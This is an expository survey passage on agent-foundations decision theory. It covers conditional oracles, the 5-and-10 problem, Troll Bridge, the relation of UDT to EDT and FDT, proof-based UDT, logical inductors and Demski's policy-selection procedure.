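Taylor's existence theorem states that such a set of programs always has at least one reflective distribution. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and the averages in step 3 are there to meet that theorem's conditions.

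A second theorem shows that in the 5-and-10 problem, the agent takes the $10 with probability 1 under every reflective distribution. In any fully mixed distribution, some oracles lead the agent to take the $5 and others lead it to take the $10, so both conditional expectations are defined, and the one for the $10 is higher. Any distribution whose oracles answer correctly about this one must therefore make the agent always take the $10. This holds at every step of the sequence, so it also holds for the limit and for any average of limits. Always taking the $5 passes the rough test, because the oracle can give any answer about an act that never happens, but it fails the stricter test because no sequence of correct answers about fully mixed distributions approaches it.

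Taylor compares the result to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory. Such an equilibrium must be the limit of situations in which every player sometimes makes each possible move by mistake, and each player's strategy must still be a best reply to those mistakes. Both ideas test an equilibrium against mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. Taylor's agent never takes the $5, whereas an agent that explores sometimes does.

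### Several acts and several agents

The construction handles two acts at a time. If there are more, Taylor splits the agent into a chain of smaller agents, each of which either takes a particular act or passes control to the next. Taylor shows that when the options are $5, $10 and $15, the chain takes the $15 with certainty. In this example, the chain avoids a possible failure in which the first agent never passes control because it thinks the second would choose badly, which leaves the second with no reason to choose well.

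Taylor later added a correction, because the chain sometimes does fail. Suppose the first agent can take a payoff of 0 or pass control, and the second can take 1/2 or 1. Consider a fully mixed distribution with these probabilities:

| | Second agent would take 1/2 | Second agent would take 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent takes 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| First agent passes control | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |

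Given that the second agent would take 1, the first has almost certainly taken 0, so the expected utility is about 0.01. Given that the second would take 1/2, the expected utility is about 0.5. The oracle therefore tells the second agent to take 1/2 and the first to pass control. As the other three probabilities shrink in the same pattern, the chain settles on 1/2 with certainty, although 1 was available. The first agent in effect threatens to take 0 if the second would take 1, and this threat influences the choice even though its probability is zero in the end.

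An agent that chooses its policy one response at a time acts as a series of separate agents, each choosing one response. In the button experiment, if each press has only a small, independent chance of being green, the oracle recommends red each time, and pressing red twice remains a possible outcome as that chance goes to zero. Conditional oracles therefore don't fix the coordination failure of UDT 1.0.

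An oracle that could name the best of several options in a single answer would avoid the bad chain and would suit UEDT, which compares whole policies. In the button experiment, the policy of pressing green twice would be worth exactly $10 under every fully mixed distribution, so the agent would choose it. But the oracle would have to compare every policy, and the existence theorem covers only finite sets of programs. Taylor left open whether reflective distributions exist for infinite sets and how to combine the approach with uncertainty about mathematics.

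When several of these agents play a game, they consult the same oracle, so their moves can be correlated. If every combination of moves has positive probability, the agents are in equilibrium exactly when each agent's moves all have the same expected utility, conditional on the agent making them. There are also equilibria in which some moves have probability zero.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible. With the earlier payoffs, suppose both agents nearly always cooperate and their rare defections nearly always coincide. Defecting is then worth about 1 and cooperating about 2, so they keep cooperating. If they nearly always defect and their rare acts of cooperation seldom coincide, cooperating is worth about 0 and defecting about 1, so they keep defecting. The limit gives each act a value, but that value depends on how often the agents' mistakes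 would coincide, even though they never actually make them.

The agents can also miss a good outcome in a game of Chicken. In one version, each driver's expected payoff would be 4.05 if each independently went straight with probability 10%. This isn't an equilibrium, because a driver who knew the other's strategy would prefer to go straight. There is a range of equilibria in which each driver gets 4.

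### An act that exploration can't reach

In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent can never see a full box and take both boxes, however much it explores. An EDT agent that sees a full box must therefore assign probability zero to two-boxing.

*CDT=EDT=UDT* points out that some forms of exploration make matters worse. Suppose the agent refuses to perform any act it is too confident it will perform. When it sees a full box, it is certain it will take one box, so the rule makes it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. Demski had expected an EDT agent to take both boxes here, but called this "a really weird reason" to do so.

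Random exploration avoids that result but leaves the decision arbitrary. Demski considers an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time by combining the bets of many simple traders. The agent never finds out what would happen if it took both boxes when the box is full, so experience never settles bets about that outcome. If its designer includes a rich trader that bets on disaster after two-boxing, the agent takes one box. If the trader instead bets that two-boxing will be wonderful, the agent takes both, and it then sees a full box only when it is about to explore by taking only one box.

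A conditional oracle doesn't help an agent that conditions on seeing the full box. If the predictor simulates the agent using the same oracle, the simulation and the agent respond the same way. Seeing a full box and then taking both boxes therefore has probability zero under every distribution, even a fully mixed one, so there is no sequence from which to take a limit.

Evaluating policies instead of acts helps here. If the agent sometimes picks its whole policy at random, the policy of taking both boxes on seeing the large one full has a positive probability, even though the agent never gets to carry it out. The agent can then use UEDT to compare that policy with taking one box, and UEDT recommends taking one box.

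### Troll Bridge

A predictor can also punish exploration directly. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying away is worth 0. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. This can mislead an agent that chooses by looking for proofs. In the 5-and-10 problem, let S be "if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the $5. S is then true, because as a material conditional it can be false only if the agent takes the $10. The agent can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S is true" by examining its own program.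 By Löb's theorem it can then prove S, so it takes the $5.

The chicken rule blocks this argument. An agent that proved it wouldn't take the $10 would take it, so it can't prove this unless its logic is inconsistent. Troll Bridge shows that the rule makes a different bad proof possible.

Consider an EDT agent that gives probability zero to anything it can disprove. If the probability of crossing is zero, it crosses, and if the probability of staying is zero, it stays. Otherwise it chooses the option with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Now let S be "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

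1. Suppose I can prove S, and suppose I cross.
2. I am certain that crossing brings −10, which is worse than staying. So I can't have crossed because it had the higher expected utility.
3. The only other reason is that I gave crossing probability zero.
4. The troll blows up the bridge in that case, so I get −10.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent now values crossing at −10, so it doesn't cross. But if it crossed because crossing had higher expected utility, the troll would not blow up the bridge.

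The agent never weighs the risk that its logic is inconsistent and that it might cross for the wrong reason, though this would be a reasonable worry. If it gave this risk a probability of p, the expected utility of crossing would be 10(1 − p) − 10p, and it would cross whenever p was below 1/2. If the explosion had a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, the agent should cross unless it was almost certain of an explosion. But the same proof still applies, and the agent stays away.

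Eisenstat's argument still works after several changes to the agent. If the agent crosses when the two options are equal, the troll can treat a tie as another bad reason for crossing. The agent doesn't need to know every logical truth, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. If the agent explores at random, the troll can blow up the bridge then too. A logical inductor that faces the bridge repeatedly may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then discover the proof and stop.

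By contrast, an ordinary reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring and gets blown up each time. Demski doesn't count this as the same problem, because the learner's behavior depends on its initial beliefs and is a sensible response to what happens.

An earlier presentation, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, describes an agent that relies only on proofs. One act pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other pays 5. The agent takes the first act only if it can prove that doing so pays 10. If it found such a proof, Peano arithmetic could prove that the agent takes the first act and gets 10, and therefore that it is itself consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent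 system can do that. The agent can therefore prove that the first act would pay 0. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that this isn't a real consequence of the act.

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning against crossing was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and had better not cross. Demski accepts that an agent limited to proofs must not cross, since it can't prove that crossing is safe. But an agent that works with probabilities could risk crossing. Demski compares it to a chess player considering a strange move, who should work out where the move leads before deciding that only a bad player would make it. Otherwise the player may reject the move as insane when it only looks insane because the player avoids it.

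Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion, since it would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion. In the gene problem, an agent that knew how it chose could conclude that its policy was no evidence about its genes, whereas here the agent's knowledge of how it chooses creates the bad news.

Comparing policies instead of acts makes no difference at the bridge. The agent observes nothing before choosing, so its policy is a single act, and the proof also applies to the policy of crossing. A UEDT agent whose prior incorporates the proof therefore does not cross. It could cross if it used a prior from before it found the proof, but it would then have to be updateless about mathematics as well as about its observations.

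Agents that search for proofs can reject good acts in problems as simple as 5 and 10 if they lack the chicken rule, but they can fail at Troll Bridge if they have it. Demski considers the first failure much more common and so doesn't recommend dropping the rule. The alternatives are to find another way to exclude bad proofs, perhaps through a full theory of what would follow if a program returned a different output, or to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard. Taylor's conditional oracles don't use the chicken rule, but *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* leaves open whether a similar troll could defeat them.

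## Whether updateless decision theory is conditioning on facts about a program

In the Troll Bridge problem, "I cross" is a claim about the agent's own program, and the agent can prove things about it. Wei Dai thinks an agent's choice should always be understood this way. If Dai is right, UDT may be UEDT for an agent that treats its policy as a mathematical fact.

### The argument for identity

The argument has four premises:

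1. The agent is a program S, and it has a description of its own code.
2. "My policy maps M to H" means that S returns H when it receives M as input, or S('M') = 'H'.
3. This is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers, because S returns the same output for the same input wherever it runs.
4. An agent that hasn't yet worked out the output can condition on it as on any other statement.

The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes

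E(u | S computes π)

under a fixed prior. This is the formula for UEDT with "S computes π" in place of "my policy is π".

Dai's first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows how such a calculation works. It presents counterfactual mugging as a short program that starts the agent with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S pays. If it lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction procedure on S and adds $10,000 if the procedure forecasts payment. Let a be the probability of that forecast given that S pays, and b the probability given that S refuses.

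Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000a) = $50 + $5,000a

Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000b) = $100 + $5,000b

Paying is better when a exceeds b by more than 0.01. The agent needs only a view about how two computations are related, and doesn't have to consider causes or which side of the coin it is on.

Dai's post doesn't say that a and b are conditional probabilities. It leaves them to the program's "mathematical intuition", which has to cover not only exact copies of S but also programs related to it in other ways, such as one that always returns the first bit of S's output. McAllister writes the expected utility of a mapping f as

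EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where M is the mathematical intuition and E ranges over possible courses of events. If M(f, E) is the probability of E given that S computes f, this is UEDT. But M could also be calculated by intervening on S's output, and then it would be a different theory. The identity therefore depends on the fourth premise.

### Dai's own reading

Dai has since explained that the original UDT was meant to condition as EDT does, using a distribution that is uncertain about mathematics. A reader asked why this uncertainty was necessary, since problems like Newcomb's and Parfit's hitchhiker seem solvable without it. Dai answered that the agent needs it to give "I make this decision" a meaning. A designer could make "I" a basic term in the agent's beliefs, but Dai expected this to cause many problems and used the agent's source code instead. To condition on different outputs of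 that code, the agent must be uncertain which one the code produces.

Another forum writer motivated UDT with a world made of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Some of these rules can be run backward as easily as forward, so they don't distinguish causes from effects. Suppose several computers in this world run the same program, and its output controls robot arms. The program receives a complete description of the world's initial state, so it has no ordinary uncertainty. But it can still search the description for copies of itself and evaluate what follows if it returns a particular output.

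Nate Soares recalled that Dai declined to co-author *Functional Decision Theory* partly because of its emphasis on causal graphs. Dai confirmed this, saying that conditioning seemed simpler and more elegant, and that no argument for the graphs had been compelling. Dai also worried that readers would wonder what had changed, since UDT had begun as an evidential theory. But Dai acknowledged that the evidential version had unsolved problems and was glad to see others explore the alternative.

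### Functional decision theory

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) also compares outputs of its decision procedure, but it intervenes on the output instead of conditioning on it. For a single choice a, the two theories can be written as:

UDT, on Dai's reading: maximize E(u | S outputs a)

FDT: maximize E(u | do(S outputs a))

To use the second formula, the agent needs a graph of everything that depends on S's output, in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both display 7336, even on opposite sides of the universe, because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors aren't dependent in this way, because replacing one with a green calculator won't change the color of the other.

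Yudkowsky and Soares argue that conditional probabilities mix these two kinds of connection. Suppose an agent can take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we may suspect she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she actually took the $100, then taking the $1 instead would have left her $99 poorer. Philosophers draw the same distinction with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful.

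The example of the stranger is a weaker objection to Dai's version. S would receive a different input if it saw a stranger, and its output for that input is a separate mathematical fact. Learning that S takes the $1 when it sees no stranger therefore gives the agent no reason to believe there is a stranger, though it might give the agent reason to believe something odd about mathematics.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some supporters of FDT hope to define an evidential version with essentially Dai's formula. They don't adopt this version because nobody has a formal definition of probability conditional on a false mathematical statement. They also consider asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function, which avoids supposing that the actual function has an output it doesn't have. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the actual function, so the agent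 would still have to imagine that function behaving differently.

FDT has a similar gap because it takes the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps FDT's largest open problem. MacDermott and colleagues add that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know. They consider UEDT, which needs only correlations, "probably an adequate substitute for FDT" because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

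### Conditioning on where one is

Some of Dai's supporters think EDT fails for a reason that doesn't apply to UDT. In one technical discussion, a researcher proposed maximizing E(u | S outputs a) and called this EDT. Another replied that it was the original UDT, and that EDT's problems come from conditioning on facts about who or where the agent is. The first researcher agreed that it was UDT 1.0.

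On this view, a UDT agent considers a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where it is among them. In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent errs because it considers only the worlds where a letter arrives.

The absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle about imperfect memory, shows how an agent can make this kind of mistake without a predictor. A driver will pass up to two identical exits and can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, her policy is worth

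4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Her expected payoff at the start, 4p − 3p², is highest when p is 2/3, where it is about 1.33. Now suppose she reaches an exit, updates on being there, and counts each possible journey once for every exit on it, so journeys that include both exits count double. She then maximizes 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p) instead, which leads her to drive on with probability 0.53. That policy's expected payoff at the start is only about 1.28.

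But she can update on her location without making this mistake. If she keeps the probability of each journey unchanged and divides it equally among the exits on that journey, her expected utility is again 4p − 3p². The mistake therefore comes from combining EDT with certain rules for updating. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that some of these rules have independent support as rules for forming beliefs, so it isn't enough to object that they work badly with EDT.

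A more basic difficulty is how an agent that is part of the world can identify which part it is. *Naturalized induction* counts this as a problem for both EDT and CDT, but not for theories in which an agent chooses the output of its algorithm. The essay does not treat problems like the smoking lesion as refuting EDT. It also gives little weight to EDT's failure to be updateless, because an EDT agent that could modify itself would immediately become updateless.

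### Betting on the past

Johannes Treutlein proposed a position between EDT and UDT in a discussion of Betting on the Past, a problem the philosopher Arif Ahmed published in 2014. In the problem, Alice has to choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

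If Alice takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. An EDT agent therefore takes Bet 2. A CDT agent that regards the past as fixed gives P some probability q. It values Bet 1 at $11q − $1 and Bet 2 at $11q − $10, so it takes Bet 1.

A UDT agent takes Bet 2. Treutlein wondered whether it still would if the bet concerned a much earlier state of the world, perhaps at the birth of the universe, before anything like Alice's algorithm existed. A defender of UDT replied that the date doesn't matter, because Alice isn't trying to change the past. By taking Bet 2, she makes it true that the past was always going to lead to Bet 2. A program likewise determines the result it computes without changing its own code.

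Treutlein accepted this but asked whether any difference from evidential reasoning was left. The version of EDT that Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld favored chooses the policy that maximizes

Σ U(o) · P(o | π)

over outcomes o, using a prior, and then applies that policy to what the agent has observed. Treutlein thought it differed from UDT only in using ordinary Bayesian conditioning where UDT uses some form of logical conditioning. Apart from problems that depend on being updateless, Treutlein hadn't found any formally specified problem where EDT and UDT disagreed. But Treutlein wasn't sure that the proposal worked, or which theory would be easier to formalize if they turned out to be the same.

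### Proofs instead of probabilities

Proof-based UDT does not use conditional probabilities. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the algorithm has a finite set of policies, a list of possible outcomes from best to worst, and a program that represents the world. For each outcome, starting with the best, it goes through each policy π and searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that if S computes π, the world program produces that outcome. It returns the first policy for which such a proof exists. If no proof exists for any policy and outcome, it returns the first policy in its set.

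Soares and Fallenstein apply this to the researcher who blackmails an agent using a copy of its original code. The possible losses are $0, $100 million and $150 million. The algorithm first looks for a policy that it can prove loses nothing. It can't prove this about paying, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It can prove it about refusing, because the copy would refuse too and the researcher wouldn't deploy the virus, so the algorithm refuses. Nobody has to tell the algorithm where its copies are, because it has to identify them to complete the proof.

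Treutlein asked whether this was just an elaborate way of specifying conditional probabilities. If an agent can prove that π leads to outcome o, the probability of o given π should be 1. This holds if the agent gives π a positive probability. If π has probability zero, the conditional probability is undefined, while the material conditional "if S computes π, the outcome is o" is true for every o.

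The algorithm can make bad recommendations when it evaluates other programs. Suppose High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm analyzes a program that always returns Low. It can prove that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. It may then recommend Med. This can't happen when the algorithm analyzes itself, provided that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it could prove that it rejects some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would then select it, contradicting the first proof. Searching for the best outcome first therefore has much the same effect as the chicken rule.

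The algorithm is a definition of good choice more than a practical procedure, because it needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists. It also does badly in a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to no more than 10, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this. The agent does and writes 1, so it earns less than the human because it is the better predictor.

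Proof-based UDT can handle chance without probabilities in simple cases. One defender suggested treating a coin toss as two deterministic worlds and ranking pairs of outcomes. In counterfactual mugging, an agent could prefer losing $100 in one world and gaining $10,000 in the other to getting nothing in both. The odds of the coin are then part of the agent's preferences. But an agent that is also uncertain about what follows from its policy needs expected utilities conditional on S computing π. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this could bring back many of EDT's difficulties, because all but one of these conditions are false.

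### Where "I choose" and "S outputs" come apart

If an agent is certain that its policy is whatever S computes, "I choose π" and "S outputs π" are true in the same possible worlds, apart from worlds of probability zero. Conditioning on one therefore gives the same probabilities as conditioning on the other. The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and takes Bet 2 whichever statement it conditions on.

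The statements can differ in truth value when something interferes with the agent, as with the agent that takes the better bill only after damage by cosmic rays. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the bills are $1 and $100, and there is a tiny chance that a ray will reverse the agent's choice and leave her needing a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that S outputs "$1", conditioning on her own act makes the $100 worth about −$900, so she takes the $1. She does this whenever she thinks S is less than about nine times as likely to output "$100" as she is to be hit.

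Conditioning on "S outputs $100" gives a different result. The ray is no more likely to strike if S has that output, so the expected utility is very close to $100, compared with close to $1 if S outputs "$1". She takes the $100, as she would under FDT. Replacing "I" with a program, as Dai does, therefore changes her choice.

In a related example, Treutlein imagined cosmic rays that replace the agent's algorithm with one that takes a green box. If we add numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance of rays, which do $1,000,000 of damage. The green box holds $1,000 and the red box holds nothing. S runs only if there are no rays, and the agent thinks S is equally likely to choose either box.

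| | Take green | Take red |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on "I take this box" | −$665,667 | $0 |
| Condition on "S outputs this box" | −$499,000 | −$499,500 |

If the agent takes the red box, it knows that there were no rays, so red looks much better when the agent conditions on its own act. S's output is no evidence about the rays, so the agent prefers green by $500 when it conditions on that output. The problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, with the rays in place of the lesion.

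These cases also help with a puzzle in MacDermott and colleagues' account. They think it makes no difference to an evidentialist whether "I" refers to a physical object or an algorithm, but they note that Dai's theory, which is evidential and concerns an algorithm, seems to disagree with UEDT about the smoking lesion. Statements about the agent's physical act and about the algorithm's output can be evidence for each other without being equally good evidence about everything else, and only the physical act is evidence about the rays.

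The agent still has to know which parts of the world depend on S. An early reader of Dai's work worried that one story could be translated into several world programs that lead to different decisions. A programmer who writes S in two places has already assumed that the agent's choice determines what happens in both. A defender replied that the world program belongs to the statement of the problem, not to its solution. This is reasonable for a thought experiment, but an agent in an unfamiliar world would have to find out for itself what depends on S.

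An agent can also be uncertain about its own code, and a proposal called policy-dependent source code uses this uncertainty. If an agent with known code A considers an act that A never performs, it supposes that its programmers wrote different code. Every possibility it considers is then logically consistent, so the agent doesn't have to condition on false mathematics or follow the chicken rule.

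A critic objected that these possibilities could be very unlike the real world. Suppose going left always pays 10, and the agent has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it imagines that its program has a built-in exception for this turn. If even 10% of the worlds that produce such programs offer enormous rewards, going right becomes evidence that the agent is in a high-reward world. The critic suspected that the agent would never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. The proposal's defender answered that it is even stranger to imagine a program with known code, designed to choose the best act, choosing a worse one. An agent that conditions on "S outputs right" keeps its code fixed and so avoids the high-reward worlds, but it has to imagine that code choosing the worse act.

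Even with the code fixed, conditioning on S's output can make an agent manage the news about mathematics. Consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box if it can prove that S one-boxes. If the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, it can prove anything, so it fills the box whatever S does. The agent is nearly sure that the axioms are consistent. But it also trusts itself, so it reasons that if S two-boxes, the likeliest explanation is that the axioms are inconsistent. Let r be the probability of inconsistency given that S two-boxes. If the axioms are consistent, two-boxing gets only $1,000, so its expected utility is

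$1,001,000r + $1,000(1 − r) = $1,000 + $1,000,000r

One-boxing gets at most $1,000,000, so the agent two-boxes if r is above 0.999. If the axioms are in fact consistent, it then finds the opaque box empty. The agent knows exactly which program it is and hasn't updated on its location, so the mistake can't come from conditioning on who or where it is. An FDT agent would one-box if its graph kept the consistency of the axioms fixed. An agent that conditions could also one-box, only if its prior didn't make two-boxing such strong evidence of inconsistency.

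## Selecting policies under uncertainty about mathematics

An agent has to be uncertain about some mathematical facts to condition on the output of its own program. One version of counterfactual mugging depends on this kind of uncertainty because Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin toss. An even digit counts as tails, so Omega asks for $100, and an odd digit counts as heads.

An agent that hasn't worked out the digit can treat it like a fair coin, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950. If the agent calculates the digit first and finds that it is even, it values paying at −$100 and refuses. Its choice can therefore depend on whether it has done a calculation that takes an ordinary computer only a moment.

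Ignoring observations doesn't help, because the agent can calculate the digit before it observes anything. The usual laws of probability also give probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, including the value of every digit of pi. A UEDT agent with a prior that obeys these laws refuses to pay when the digit is even. To pay, it needs a prior under which the digit is uncertain. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume that an agent can perform every relevant computation.

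### How a logical inductor changes its mind

A logical inductor provides probabilities of this kind. It works like a stock market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the inductor's probability for the statement. Each day:

1. A theorem prover adds some newly proved statements to a list.
2. Many simple programs, called traders, specify what they would buy and sell at any given prices.
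3. The inductor finds prices at which the traders, taken together, can't make a significant profit.
4. Traders whose bets turn out badly lose wealth and have less influence on later prices.

The defining requirement is that no trading strategy that runs reasonably fast and risks a limited amount can earn unlimited profits. So the prices become logically consistent in the limit and often reflect a pattern long before the theorem prover confirms it.

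Suppose the theorem prover will take years to reach some distant digit of pi. If "this digit is even" is priced at 50 cents, a trader could profit only if it had a quick way to tell which digits are even. If there is no quick way, a mature inductor keeps the price near 50 cents until the theorem prover settles the question, and the price then goes to $1 or $0. The agent's belief changes because it kept calculating, even though it has observed nothing outside itself.

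### Garrabrant's two obstacles

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant described two problems for agents that use these probabilities. One is that an agent gets no evidence about acts it doesn't take, as in the 5-and-10 problem. A rich trader can keep betting that taking the $10 would bring nothing, because the bet is void whenever the agent takes the $5. One reader replied that the problem doesn't arise in this example if the inductor accepts every proof as soon as it appears. It still arises when the agent doesn't have time to prove the consequences of its acts.

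Exploration forces such bets to be settled, but it also misleads the agent about predictors. Garrabrant adds a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent, and a large reward for being predicted to take the $5. Suppose the reward is $100 times the predicted probability. An agent that always took the $5 would get about $105 a round, and one that always took the $10 would get about $10. But the predictor can't tell in advance when the agent will explore, so the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes when exploring. Taking the $10 therefore always seems to bring $5 more, and the agent learns to take it. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is trying to imitate it.

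Garrabrant's other obstacle is that the agent can't be updateless about its own computations. In the example, a very powerful predictor lacks one piece of information, a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the agent learns first. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. With a reward of $100, the two main policies are worth:

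$5 on a 0, $10 on a 1: 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50

Always $10: $10

An agent that already knows the bit always takes the $10. If the bit is 0, no reward is available, and if it is 1, the agent's action doesn't affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Garrabrant thinks such situations are common, particularly in poker. People who want to be able to keep secrets also have to act the same way when they have none, even if this has social drawbacks.

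An ordinary Bayesian agent could return to the beliefs it held before learning the bit and choose the better policy. A logical inductor's earlier prices aren't a prior in this sense, because its later prices don't come from conditioning the earlier ones on a new fact. The post *Universal Inductors* looked for a way around this in order to build a version of UDT that is updateless about logic. A universal inductor receives no theorems, and its prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. Conditioning on the theorems of arithmetic replaces the theorem prover. But *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this makes an agent updateless about which logical theory it is in, not about the results of its computations. A universal inductor that has run long enough and seen enough of the early digits of pi already gives a high probability to the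 correct value of a distant digit.

Abram Demski asked whether solving the problem of untaken acts would also solve the problem of computations. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) offers a partial substitute for updatelessness, but it relies on an account, which nobody has, of what would be true if the agent's program had behaved differently.

### Letting an early state choose the policy

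Later that year Demski found a way to do without such an account. *Predictable Exploration* observes that an agent which runs its inductor for less time is easier to predict but also less intelligent. It therefore suggests using a short run to choose a policy and a long run to carry it out. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) develops this into a procedure:

1. Let n be the time available. Run the inductor for a much shorter time m, such as the logarithm of n.
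2. Take a set of policies, each of which is a program that receives the inductor's later prices and returns an act.
3. Using the prices at time m, find the policy p with the highest expected utility conditional on "my policy is p". Occasionally choose a policy at random instead.
4. Run the inductor until time n.
5. Give the later prices to the chosen policy and perform the act it returns.

Step 3 uses the formula for UDT 1.1, with the early prices as the prior and the later prices as the observation. In the mugging, one available policy is to pay even if the later prices show that the digit is even. If the early price of "the digit is even" is 50 cents, this policy is worth $4,950, so the agent selects it and pays even after calculating that the digit is even.

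The set of policies can grow over time, but only slowly. If the agent compares too many at once, it will probably choose one whose value the early prices overestimate. Slower growth gives traders time to find the overestimated policies and bet against them.

The procedure solves the 5-and-10 problem because the agent tries every policy occasionally. It also gives the desired answer in several problems that call for updateless reasoning, provided the early prices leave the right question open:

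| Problem | Policy the agent settles on | What the early prices must leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mugging with a digit of pi | pay | the digit |
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor the agent can simulate | one-box | the forecast |
| Planting flowers | plant them | whether the agent exists |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | whether the letter has arrived |

In the second problem, the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out exactly what the predictor will do. If it does this before choosing, it has no reason to leave the $1,000. If it instead selects its policy early enough, the predictor has time to reproduce the selection and respond to it. Demski considers a predictor that fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The best policy is then to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time, which with the usual amounts earns almost $50 more on average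 than always one-boxing.

In the third problem, someone examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers, but would rather plant them than never exist. Once it knows it exists, it sees no benefit in planting, so it must choose its policy before it works out that it exists. Choosing that early may be impossible if its theorem prover starts with axioms about the agent itself.

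Demski is less sure what these agents do in a prisoner's dilemma. One plausible policy is to cooperate with a probability slightly above the other player's. Two agents that did this would move toward full cooperation, but it isn't an equilibrium, because either would gain by cooperating slightly less than the other. The procedure fails on Troll Bridge, because the selection time keeps growing and is eventually long enough to find the misleading proof.

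### Knowing too little or too much

Despite these results, Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". The outcome depends on when the agent selects its policy, and the theory provides no way to choose that time. The agent also can't revise its policy afterward. A more satisfying theory would let the agent keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its earlier choice.

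The earliest prices can be almost anything because the traders have had no time to correct one another, so an agent that used them might choose a ridiculous policy. If the agent waits too long, the prices may already reflect the digit of pi. A slower schedule covers digits that are easier to compute, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies. With a base-2 logarithm, an agent that runs for a million steps selects its policy at about step 20. To select at step 1,000, it would have to run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) steps.

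Demski doubts that there is one correct moment. From outside a decision problem, we can put different agents into it and compare the results. An agent inside the problem can recover something like this view by going back to a state in which it didn't yet know what it would do, but each such state gives a somewhat different view of what depends on its choice.

Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier state to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who had already worked on the problem with Demski, replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much but leave the first decision to an even sillier selector. Soto thinks the problem is unsolvable in general, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought everything through or happened to start with a good prior. Demski would rather look for a method that respects human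 intuitions about what to be updateless about. Demski thinks an agent that is too updateless could give control to beings we don't believe exist, while one that updates too much could miss chances to cooperate.

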